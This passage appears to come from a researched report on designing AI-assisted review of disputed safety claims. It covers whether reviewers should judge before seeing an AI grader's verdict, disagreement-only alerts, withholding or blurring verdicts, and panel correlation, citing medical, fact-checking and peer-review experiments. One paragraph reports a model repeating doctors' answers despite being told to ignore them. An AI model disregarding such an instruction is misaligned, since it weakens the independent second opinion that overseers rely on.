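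Judging first did not make the radiologists more accurate. Those who judged first got 90% of findings right, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI's output at once and 94% for the AI alone, although the experiment was too small to detect a one-point difference between the two groups. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, so judging first did not take longer.

Seeing the AI's flag immediately influenced radiologists mainly on findings they tend to disagree about, which makes the result especially relevant to disputed claims. When the AI flagged one of these findings, radiologists reported it 73% of the time if they saw the flag immediately and 64% if they judged first. For other findings, the two rates were nearly the same. Fogliato and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing their main results, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that timing matters most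 where experts disagree.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with a language model. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with the help of GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who judged the cases first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

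The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice did not improve accuracy in either experiment with professionals. But in both, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so weakening its influence was likely to reduce accuracy somewhat. On a disputed safety claim, nobody knows whether the grader is more accurate than the reviewers, so there is more reason to protect the reviewers' own judgement.

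In the trial with doctors, the order also influenced the AI. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had. This overlap sometimes occurred even though the researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers. The doctors who judged first may therefore have received a less independent second opinion, which could explain part of the difference in scores between the two groups. A safety board can avoid this problem by having the grader store its verdict before it receives any reviewer's judgement.

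### Holding on to a recorded judgement

People may defend a judgement once they have written it down, even against good advice. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional readings. Most of these readings already matched the AI's, but the radiologists changed only about 5% of those that didn't. By a rough calculation, the AI agreed with the majority of the experts who had labelled the X-rays in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so the radiologists would have done better to accept the AI's reading more often.

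Radiologists who judged first also seem to have taken less interest in the AI's opinion. They called it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% among radiologists who saw it from the start. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11%. Judging first may make reviewers less likely to seek a second opinion, which is a sensible response to a disagreement.

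The doctors in the language-model trial were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, so they must have changed their answers in more than four in ten cases. One likely reason is that the doctors got arguments and a comparison with their own answers, whereas the radiologists got only flags and confidence figures. The doctors also had to state whether they were keeping or revising each response.

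The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, tested feedback after submission on a much larger scale. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI system commented on 18,946 reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. Its comments included requests to make vague criticisms more specific, pointers to passages that might answer reviewers' questions and objections to unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the comments.

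Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Neither the average scores nor the papers' chances of acceptance changed significantly. This doesn't show that reviewers resisted the AI's opinion of the papers, because the system gave no such opinion and had no access to the reviewers' scores.

A reviewer can revise a review without giving up an objection. In one example from the trial, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The new question may well have been fair, but it is also what someone would write to avoid conceding the point.

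*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey and interviews with ICLR reviewers, found that they accepted help with clarity but resisted feedback that challenged their authority to evaluate a paper. A verdict on a safety claim directly challenges that authority, so reviewers may resist it more than they would advice on wording.

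An organisation can try to make it easier for reviewers to revise their judgements. If it asks for a probability instead of a yes or no, a reviewer can move from 40% to 55% without feeling that she has reversed herself. It can also keep first judgements private until reviewers have had a chance to revise them, and ask for a reason whether or not they change their minds. None of these experiments tested such measures separately, so they are worth trying on a small scale first.

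### When the first judgement becomes a formality

Judging first achieves little if the reviewer enters whatever comes to mind and waits for the verdict. In the language-model trial, six of the 43 doctors told to judge first did not always follow the instructions. Some pasted in the case description without their own answers.

A form's default answers can make the problem worse. Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists to rate the likelihood of every finding on sliders that started at 0%. About three-quarters of the recorded estimates were 0%, and the researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had ruled these findings out or just hadn't moved the slider. A form for safety reviewers should have no default answers.

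Forensic science has a stricter version of judging first, called sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down which genetic profiles it could fit before she sees the suspect's profile, which could influence how she reads an ambiguous sample.

In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly identified a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings as that of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom a computer search had listed as a possible match. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that similarities between the prints had led the examiners to see features in the Madrid print that were really in Mayfield's.

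Linear sequential unmasking, a version that Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, lets analysts change their first reading within limits if they document the change. The first step is then harder to treat as a formality, because the analyst can't just write "probably a match" and must record specific features that others can compare with her final conclusion.

A safety board could apply the same idea to the biology claim. Before opening the trial paper, each reviewer would write down how large an effect counts as material and who bears the burden of proof. She would then read the results, record her judgement, look at the grader's evidence, and finally see its verdict. If she had set the threshold at a doubling of the odds of success, she could still lower it after seeing "not supported", but the board would know that she had.

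Sequential unmasking is harder to apply to safety cases than to fingerprints. A board can withhold the grader's verdict, but a safety case usually states the developer's conclusion at the beginning, and specialists may have read the main studies long before the review.

### Alerts that appear only on disagreement

Radiologists at 12 German breast-screening sites have used a form of disagreement-only alert, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a study known as PRAIM. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently and could choose whether to use the AI-supported software. If a radiologist using it called an examination normal and the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the alert.

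The AI group included 260,739 women whose examinations were read by at least one radiologist using the software. The AI rated 3,959 of the examinations highly suspicious, but the alert appeared in only 2,233, presumably because the radiologists had already found most of the others suspicious. The radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%, and 204 of those women had cancer. In contrast, the veterinary radiologists had changed only about 5% of the readings that conflicted with the AI. The German alerts may have been more persuasive because they were rare, marked a location and appeared only when the AI was highly suspicious.

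These figures don't show how many extra cancers the alerts helped find, since the other radiologist might have found some of the 204 anyway. They also don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. If the other radiologist also saw nothing suspicious, the woman had no further tests, so any missed cancer would be found only later.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust statistically for differences between the groups. The alert was one of two AI features. The other labelled more than half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, so a radiologist who saw no label knew before she started that the software had not classified the examination as normal. Her first reading was therefore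 not fully independent, and the higher detection rate can't be attributed to the alert alone.

The alerts added little reading time overall. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that triggered an alert and 30 seconds for those the AI classified as neither normal nor highly suspicious. Part of that difference is probably due to harder images, and the alert appeared in fewer than one in a hundred examinations.

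An AI can be useful in this role even if it is less accurate than the people it advises. An earlier simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used an AI that by itself found fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a radiologist. When the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, the two together found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone.

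If reviewers are alerted only when the grader disagrees with them, both an alert and its absence reveal the grader's verdict. Suppose a reviewer is close to even odds on a claim but records "supported", and she is working with the grader that labels 80% of false claims and 30% of true ones "unsupported". If an alert appears, she should raise her probability that the claim is false to 73%. If none appears, the grader must have agreed with her, and she should lower it to 22%. The absence of an alert should change her probability slightly more than an alert would, but the organisation has no record of that change because nobody asks her for another judgement. It could fix this by asking for a final judgement in a sample of the cases without an alert.

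The German alert also works in only one direction. It can lead a radiologist to change a reading from normal to suspicious, but it doesn't appear when she finds something suspicious and the AI doesn't. This makes sense if a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall. A safety board that alerted reviewers only when they accepted a claim the grader had rejected would push its conclusions towards rejection, and alerting them only in the opposite case would push its conclusions towards approval. When people dispute a claim because they disagree about the burden of proof, the direction of the alert favours one side, so the decision-maker should choose that direction openly.

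An organisation can also send a case to a second reviewer when the grader and the first reviewer disagree, without telling the first reviewer. In the 2010s Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test, used its e-rater program to check human essay scores. A trained marker and the program scored each essay separately. If the scores were close, the human score stood; otherwise, another person marked the essay. ETS later described a version in which it averaged the two scores when they were close.

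With this arrangement, the original marker doesn't have to defend or revise anything, and only essays with a large gap need extra work. However, it can't catch mistakes that the marker and the program share. The number of large gaps also depends on how harshly the program grades. If it were as harsh as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's audit, a limit of 100 points out of 1,000 would send a large share of essays to another marker even if the human marks were sound.

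When a reviewer and the grader disagree about a safety claim, another reviewer would be more useful if the board asked her to find out why. Otherwise, she may only add a vote for one side. If the first reviewer or the grader has misread the trial, the board can correct the mistake. If they disagree about the burden of proof, the decision-maker has to settle that question.

### What two judgements allow an organisation to measure

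An organisation that shows reviewers the verdict before the case or alongside it gets only their final judgement, so it can't tell what a particular reviewer would have concluded alone. If reviewers judge each case before they see the verdict, the organisation can compare their judgements before and after seeing it. On claims with known answers, it can then separate the mistakes the verdict corrected from those it caused.

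Suppose a panel gets 70 of 100 claims right before it sees the verdicts and 78 right afterwards. It may have corrected 10 mistakes and abandoned 2 correct answers, or corrected 20 and abandoned 12. The totals are the same, but the verdicts did much more damage in the second case. An organisation that cares most about protecting good human judgement would prefer the first.

*Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar pair of measures for an AI that responds to a person's list of possible answers with a list of its own. Counterfactual harm occurs when the person's list contained the truth and the AI's list leaves it out. Complementarity means that the AI supplies the truth when the person has missed it. A user sets a limit for each kind of failure:

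P(AI's list omits the truth | person's list contains it) ≤ *ε*

P(AI's list omits the truth | person's list omits it) ≤ *δ*

An organisation can calculate the same kind of rates for its reviewers' final judgements. In the example with fewer changes, the panel abandoned 2 of its 70 correct answers (3%) and corrected 10 of its 30 mistakes (33%). In the example with more changes, it abandoned 17% of its correct answers and corrected 67% of its mistakes. Noorani and colleagues' method adjusts the AI's lists over time to stay within the limits, but it has to be given the right answer after each problem, so it can't be used on disputed claims.

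Without right answers, an organisation can still check whether the reviewers who moved towards the verdict had been unsure or confident, and whether the panel's opinions became more alike. The veterinary radiologists agreed with one another more when they saw the AI's output from the start than when they judged first (0.55 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). More agreement might mean that the reviewers had learned from the output or that they had copied it.

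Response times are harder to interpret. Kovach and colleagues found that people who took longer after seeing the AI's label tended to revise more. This doesn't mean that thinking longer caused them to revise, because deciding how far to move the slider also takes time.

Reviewers who change their judgement after seeing the verdict sometimes do so only because they looked again. In the ICLR trial, reviewers revised about a third as often without feedback as with it. A safety board could ask a random share of its reviewers to reconsider their judgement before they see the verdict, and compare their changes with those of reviewers who have seen it.

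The board should also leave enough time for revision. ICLR reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to it. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that the early reviewers were more organised and engaged, but they also had more time. If a board reveals the verdict the day before a decision, its reviewers may make few changes only because they are in a hurry.

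## Showing the verdict in some cases and not in others

An organisation can show reviewers the verdict only when the grader is confident, replace an exact probability with a rough category, or let the grader decide some cases without a person. There are too many possible rules to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to predict how well an untested rule will work. Two of the three economists also worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists. The figures here come from the August 2026 version of the paper.

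### Predicting how well a rule will work

The method covers yes-or-no questions with a right answer, such as whether a statement is true. For each case, an AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that the answer is yes. *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees this probability decides correctly:

*V*(*x*) = P(the person decides correctly | she learns that the AI puts the probability at *x*)

A reviewer who sees the AI's probability, *x*, might combine it with strong evidence of her own, ignore it or stop paying attention. *V*(*x*) measures only how often reviewers who see *x* are right, however they respond to it. An organisation can estimate *V*(*x*) by showing reviewers the AI's probability in every case and recording their accuracy at each level.

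It can then work out the effect of giving people less detail. A less detailed rule shows the same number for every case in a group, and that number must be the group's average to avoid misleading people.

In an invented example, the AI's probability is 0.5 in half of the cases and 0.9 in the other half. People decide correctly 66% of the time when they see 0.5 and 82% of the time when they see 0.9, so *V*(0.5) = 0.66 and *V*(0.9) = 0.82. If the organisation shows the exact figures, people are right in 74% of all cases, the average of the two. It could instead show the average probability, 0.7, in every case. If *V*(0.7) = 0.70, this lowers accuracy by four percentage points, but if *V*(0.7) = 0.77, it raises accuracy by three.

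The result depends on whether the curve is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. In the example, the midpoint of the line from *V*(0.5) to *V*(0.9) is at 0.74, so the curve can be convex if *V*(0.7) is 0.70 but not if it is 0.77. When the whole curve is convex, merging cases cannot raise accuracy, so full disclosure is at least as good as any vaguer rule.

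A person who reasons perfectly, always makes the same effort and has evidence independent of the AI's will have a convex curve, because more exact information can't hurt her. Real people's curves may not be convex, perhaps because they search carefully when they see 0.7, but at 0.9 they take a quick look and sometimes overrule the AI on a hunch. If so, showing them the vague figure keeps them searching carefully in cases where the exact one would have made them careless.

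The organisation can also let the AI decide some cases alone. If it adopts the answer the AI rates as more likely, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Cases where *V*(*x*) is lower than that are better decided by the AI alone. In the example, people who see 0.9 are right 82% of the time, while the AI alone would be right 90% of the time. At 0.5 the AI would be right only half the time, and people do better. If the AI decides the first group and people decide the second, overall accuracy is 78%, higher than with full disclosure or with the vague rule at its best.

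A perfect reasoner would never do worse than the AI alone, since she could always adopt its answer. If people do worse than it, they are overruling the AI too often.

All of this rests on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or the rule that produced the number.

### Five rules for checking facts

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages, using almost 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They learned the right answer after each statement and earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, with the chance of a further prize.

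These people were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right on 62% of statements. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by adopting the AI's answer. The curve looked roughly convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

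The researchers used this curve to predict the accuracy of five rules. They added the rules to their registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), on 30 August, before testing them with new participants in September. Each new participant judged eight statements under each rule.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
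|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people get no help with the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

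Every prediction came within 1.6 points of the result. The two largest misses, in the first and third rows, are significant at the 5% level but not at 1%. The method was a good guide to which rules work better than others.

The best rule resembles the confidence-based routing in Google DeepMind's experiments. After the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People do about equally well across the range from 33% to 69%.

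When people made all the decisions, three levels worked as well as exact figures. The levels appeared as numbers (24%, 57% and 81%), so the result may not hold for labels such as "supported" and "unclear". Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may not treat a worded recommendation from an opaque algorithm as a signal of known strength.

Seeing the AI's probability made people work less. They opened the search link for 37% of statements, compared with 42% without the AI's help, and spent 45 seconds on each instead of 48. The drop was largest when the AI was confident, with people taking about 40% less time at a probability of 100% than at 50%. But the evidence they gathered was hardly any worse overall. It got noticeably worse only for statements the AI gave a probability below 25%, where it pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. Hiding the AI's probability would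 therefore have lowered accuracy more than the extra effort raised it.

People's main mistake was trusting their own findings too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. This is the reverse of the result for radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight. If safety reviewers are more like the fact-checkers, showing them evidence that the grader is reliable will help less than showing them their own past mistakes. This analysis was not preregistered and depends on further assumptions about how people combine evidence.

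The researchers also calculated how accurate a formula could be if it combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's. It would have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best rule. On this task, then, an organisation would gain almost nothing by collecting people's judgements and combining them with the AI's.

### The same task with a newer model

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, using 5,000 of the statements. They replaced only the AI's probabilities and assumed the curve would stay the same, without running a new experiment with people.

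| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best rule | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best rule beat the AI alone by more than two points with the older model, but by only about 0.4 points before rounding with the newer one. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but on most of those they are barely better than the AI. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower accuracy by more than three points.

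Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key rather than the AI. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Even for facts from Wikipedia, a small measured difference between people and a strong AI can depend on the quality of the answer key.

### Reasons to hold a verdict back

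A reviewer may follow a verdict because she fears being blamed for overruling it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers more from a mistake if she made it by departing from a recommendation. For example, a judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime may face more criticism if an algorithm had advised against the release.

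Here is an invented version for a safety board. The board considers it four times as bad to release a dangerous model as to block a safe one. A reviewer who agrees should recommend blocking the model when the chance of danger exceeds this threshold:

cost of blocking a safe model / (cost of blocking a safe model + cost of releasing a dangerous one) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Now suppose the grader recommends blocking. If she overrules it and the model proves dangerous, she expects blame that is as bad for her as blocking five safe models. This adds 5 to the denominator, so her threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If the probability of danger is 15% given all the evidence, including the grader's verdict, she will recommend blocking a model that the board would want to release.

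McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the algorithm's probability when it is close to the decision threshold, because there it gives the person little help in choosing but can still put pressure on her. Further from the threshold, the information is more likely to be worth the pressure. They prove that an algorithm that can also output "don't know" can always support decisions at least as good as those the person or the algorithm would make alone, provided that "don't know" creates no pressure of its own. For someone who feels no pressure from the probability, withholding it only removes useful information.

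This theory has no experiment to support it, but it conflicts with the fact-checking results less than it seems to. Both suggest that reviewers can manage without the AI's opinion in borderline cases. When the AI is confident, McLaughlin and Spiess would show its opinion to the reviewer, while Agarwal and colleagues would not give the reviewer the case at all.

The fact-checkers had no reason to fear blame, but a safety reviewer whose name is on a decision might have reason to. However, concern for reputation can also discourage reviewers from following the AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that a worker who always follows the AI may appear to contribute little. An organisation would need to know which worry is stronger among its own reviewers before withholding verdicts on these grounds.

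People also disagree about which cases are borderline when a claim is disputed. A reviewer who puts the burden of proof on the developer might block a model at a 10% chance of danger, while a colleague might wait for 50%. If the board hides the grader's probabilities between 40% and 60%, the colleague can decide borderline cases without the pressure of seeing its estimate, but the first reviewer still sees the estimate in the cases they find borderline.

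McLaughlin and Spiess's other remedy is to issue fewer of the recommendations that people are afraid to overrule. A safety board should be wary of this. The grader would sometimes approve a model that it would block if it decided alone, and anyone who didn't know about the adjustment would misunderstand the verdict.

The risk that reviewers will put in less effort is a reason to blur confident verdicts rather than borderline ones. Agarwal and colleagues report that recruiters in a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua were more accurate with a less precise AI, and that a more precise one cut their effort by nearly 40%. If accuracy depends only on the probability people see, the recruiters' accuracy can't have been a convex function of that probability. The fact-checkers had less effort to cut, because they spent under a minute on each statement and the AI saved them only a few seconds. A specialist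 who would otherwise spend two days on a safety case could cut much more, so the fact-checking result is not strong evidence that she would keep up her effort.

An organisation has a reason to withhold a weak grader's verdicts altogether when the grader and the reviewer have some of the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who double-count evidence that they and the AI both have. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and its advice is best hidden until it adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting. The radiologists' results partly fit this, since predictions in the middle of the range lowered their accuracy.

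### Telling reviewers that the grader has no verdict

If an organisation withholds a verdict, it has to decide whether to tell the reviewer that it has done so. A deferral notice, which is a message that the AI is leaving the case to her, can change how she works.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had been too uncertain to classify any of them alone. Participants saw 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

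With only the notice, people were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. The researchers believe the notice led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long people took. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. Averaged over photographs with and without the notice, people were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the prediction and 60.2% when they did not.

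The prediction hurt accuracy because participants were more likely to disagree with the AI when it was wrong, and so could be misled. When the AI was right, most already agreed with it, so the prediction changed few answers. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

This is not good evidence against showing a calibrated probability. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, so "animal present" was no more informative than a coin toss. A calibrated display would have shown "50%", which people might have ignored. The researchers also doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, tasks or levels of expertise.

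A later experiment with clinicians found that a deferral notice can do harm when the AI gives a verdict on some questions but not others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians treat patients with severe breathing problems in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and an AI scored each condition separately. For one group, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". They also hid a few correct scores, because no real system would identify its errors perfectly.

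The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or the researchers had marked it for hiding.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Deferral notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The last two columns are shares of the patients who needed the treatment and of those who did not, respectively. Hiding the scores removed the extra unnecessary treatments, but missed treatments stayed as common as before. Clinicians may have read the notice as "no diagnosis", although they had all ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have diagnosed the condition. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily and drawn attention away from the others.

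The extra misses came mainly from clinicians who had not used such tools at work. Their miss rate rose by 13 points, compared with two points for those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

Reviewing a safety case is more like the clinicians' task than the photograph task, because a safety case covers several hazards. If the grader gives verdicts on biology and hacking but none on manipulation, reviewers may assume that manipulation is fine. The board could require reviewers to write a judgement on every hazard, and could state next to each hazard without a verdict why there is none. However, the clinicians also had to give an answer for every condition, and that did not prevent the problem.

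Withholding advice in one case can also affect how people treat advice in the next. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and it withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received the same advice on the last two decisions.

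People who considered themselves experts switched to the AI's choice 53.3% of the time if it had sometimes given no advice, and 38.2% of the time if it had always given advice. Everyone else switched slightly less often if the AI had sometimes given no advice (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that self-described experts tire of reconciling constant advice with their own view.

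Other explanations are possible. On two of the middle four decisions, the AI that always advised recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen well, which may have annoyed the confident ones. The silence was also random, contrary to the explanation participants had read. Switching to the AI's choice didn't always improve a decision, because every question had two good answers. Still, if silence changes how people respond to later advice, *V*(*x*) is not fixed, and a curve from an experiment with an AI that always advises may give the wrong forecast for an AI that is sometimes silent.

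### What silence reveals

A reviewer who knows the rule for withholding can learn something from a missing verdict, and what she learns depends on the rule.

| When the organisation withholds the verdict | What a missing verdict means |
|---|---|
| At random | Nothing about the verdict |
| When the grader's probability is between 40% and 60% | The grader is unsure |
| When the grader confidently rejects the claim, to avoid swaying reviewers | The grader confidently rejects the claim |
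| When the developer prefers not to show it | The verdict is probably unfavourable |

The third rule defeats its own purpose once reviewers learn about it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people read a withheld probability as the average of the hidden range, but note that the pressure to comply may return if withholding it suggests an especially high or low risk.

An organisation can make a missing verdict less informative by also hiding some other verdicts at random. Suppose that 10 of every 100 verdicts are confident rejections, and the organisation hides all of them. If it also hides 10 of the other 90 at random, only half of the missing verdicts are confident rejections. But reviewers also lose 10 verdicts that might have helped them.

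Keeping the rule for showing verdicts secret is a poor alternative. Reviewers will guess at the rule, and those who guess differently will draw different conclusions from a missing verdict. They may also work out the rule after enough cases.

When the developer decides whether to show the verdict, withholding it can reveal almost as much as showing it. Suppose that a grader scores safety cases from 1 to 5, and everybody knows that each developer has its score. Developers with a 5 will publish it. Reviewers will then assume that unpublished scores average less than 3, so developers with a 4 or a 3 will publish theirs too, and those with a 2 will follow for the same reason. In the end only developers with a 1 withhold their score, and reviewers can infer it. This breaks down if reviewers don't draw the inference, or if a developer can plausibly claim that it never ran the grader.

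A developer can gain more from a vague rule than from silence. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Rayo and Segal that someone who commits to a disclosure rule in advance generally does best by grouping cases into coarse categories. Suppose half of the developer's claims have a 90% chance of being true and half have a 30% chance, and the board accepts any claim at 60% or above. If the board sees the exact figures, it accepts only the stronger half. If the developer's rule labels every claim "supported", the label is perfectly calibrated at an average of 60%, and the board accepts them all, including the weak ones. The board should therefore choose the categories itself.

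### Where the method breaks down for disputed claims

An organisation can estimate *V*(*x*) only if it knows which decisions were correct. On a disputed safety claim, it can only count how often reviewers agree with a chosen panel, so the "best" rule will be the one that produces the most agreement. If the panel puts the burden of proof on the developer, the method will select whichever display leads reviewers to do the same.

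The grader's probabilities also have to be calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust GPT-4o's figures because they had tens of thousands of statements with known answers. Nobody can do the same for disputed claims, and poor calibration matters most when the grader decides alone. Suppose the grader reports 90% but is right only 57% of the time. The organisation would let it decide, although the fact-checkers' curve predicts that people shown the correct figure would be right 64% of the time. The comparison with the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept for a decision about releasing a dangerous model.

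A safety board also sees too few similar cases to draw its own curve. The first stage of the fact-checking experiment used 45,030 judgements to draw one. If reviewers were right 70% of the time, a board would need about 320 independent judgements to measure their accuracy to within five percentage points at even a single probability. Safety cases differ from one another, and each new model may change both the grader and the question.

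Finally, reviewers and graders often rely on the same documents, which undermines the assumption that only the displayed probability matters. Suppose a reviewer has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If that evidence gives no indication of whether any of the claims are true, and the display reads 50%, she is right half of the time. If the evidence settles every claim, half as true and half as false, but the display still gives the average of 50%, she is right every time. The fact-checkers' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones). The correlation would probably be much higher between two readers of the same biology trial.

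The method can still help with the factual parts of a disputed claim. Many safety cases raise questions such as whether the grader copied a confidence interval correctly or whether a test the developer cites took place. A board could collect enough of these questions to learn when reviewers do better with the grader's answer, when they do better without it, and when the question is best left to the grader. The board can't use this method to decide whether to show a verdict on what counts as material help, so it has to choose that rule on other grounds and tell reviewers what it is.

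## Panels of reviewers and checks on the grader

A decision-maker who wants to guard against one person's mistakes can ask several people to review the same claim. This works best if the reviewers make different mistakes. Showing all of them the grader's verdict can make each reviewer more accurate and still leave the decision-maker worse informed, because the reviewers then tend to be wrong about the same claims.

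### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Suppose *n* reviewers each estimate the probability that a claim is false. Their errors have the same variance, *s*², and any two reviewers' errors have the same correlation, *r*. If the decision-maker averages the estimates, the error of the average has this variance:

variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the variance of the average falls to *s*²/*n*. If *r* is 1, the average is no better than a single reviewer. In general, the panel is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers.

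Five reviewers whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers. If each reviewer is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of their five estimates is typically off by 15 points, compared with 9 for five independent reviewers. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because a panel with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than two independent reviewers.

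A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in each reviewer's error comes from something the reviewers share. The grader's verdict is one possible source, but reviewers may also have read the same paper or trained in the same field, so hiding the verdict doesn't bring the correlation down to 0.

Disclosure can still be worthwhile if the verdict makes each reviewer much more accurate. Suppose it cuts the typical individual error from 20 points to 14 and leaves the errors with a correlation of 0.5. The average of five reviewers is then off by 11 points. Without disclosure, the average would be off by 9 points if the reviewers' errors were independent, so disclosure would make it less accurate. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by 13 points without disclosure, so disclosure would make it more accurate.

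### Three reviewers and a better grader

The same thing happens with yes-or-no verdicts. In this example, half of all claims are false, three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and the grader is right 80% of the time. The reviewers and the grader are each as accurate on true claims as on false ones.

| How the board reaches its decision | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Majority of the reviewers, who have not seen the verdict | 78.4% |
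| The grader alone | 80% |
| The grader, unless all three reviewers independently disagree with it | 84.7% |
| Majority of the reviewers, each of whom copies the grader half the time | 80.8% |
| Majority of the reviewers, who always copy the grader | 80% |

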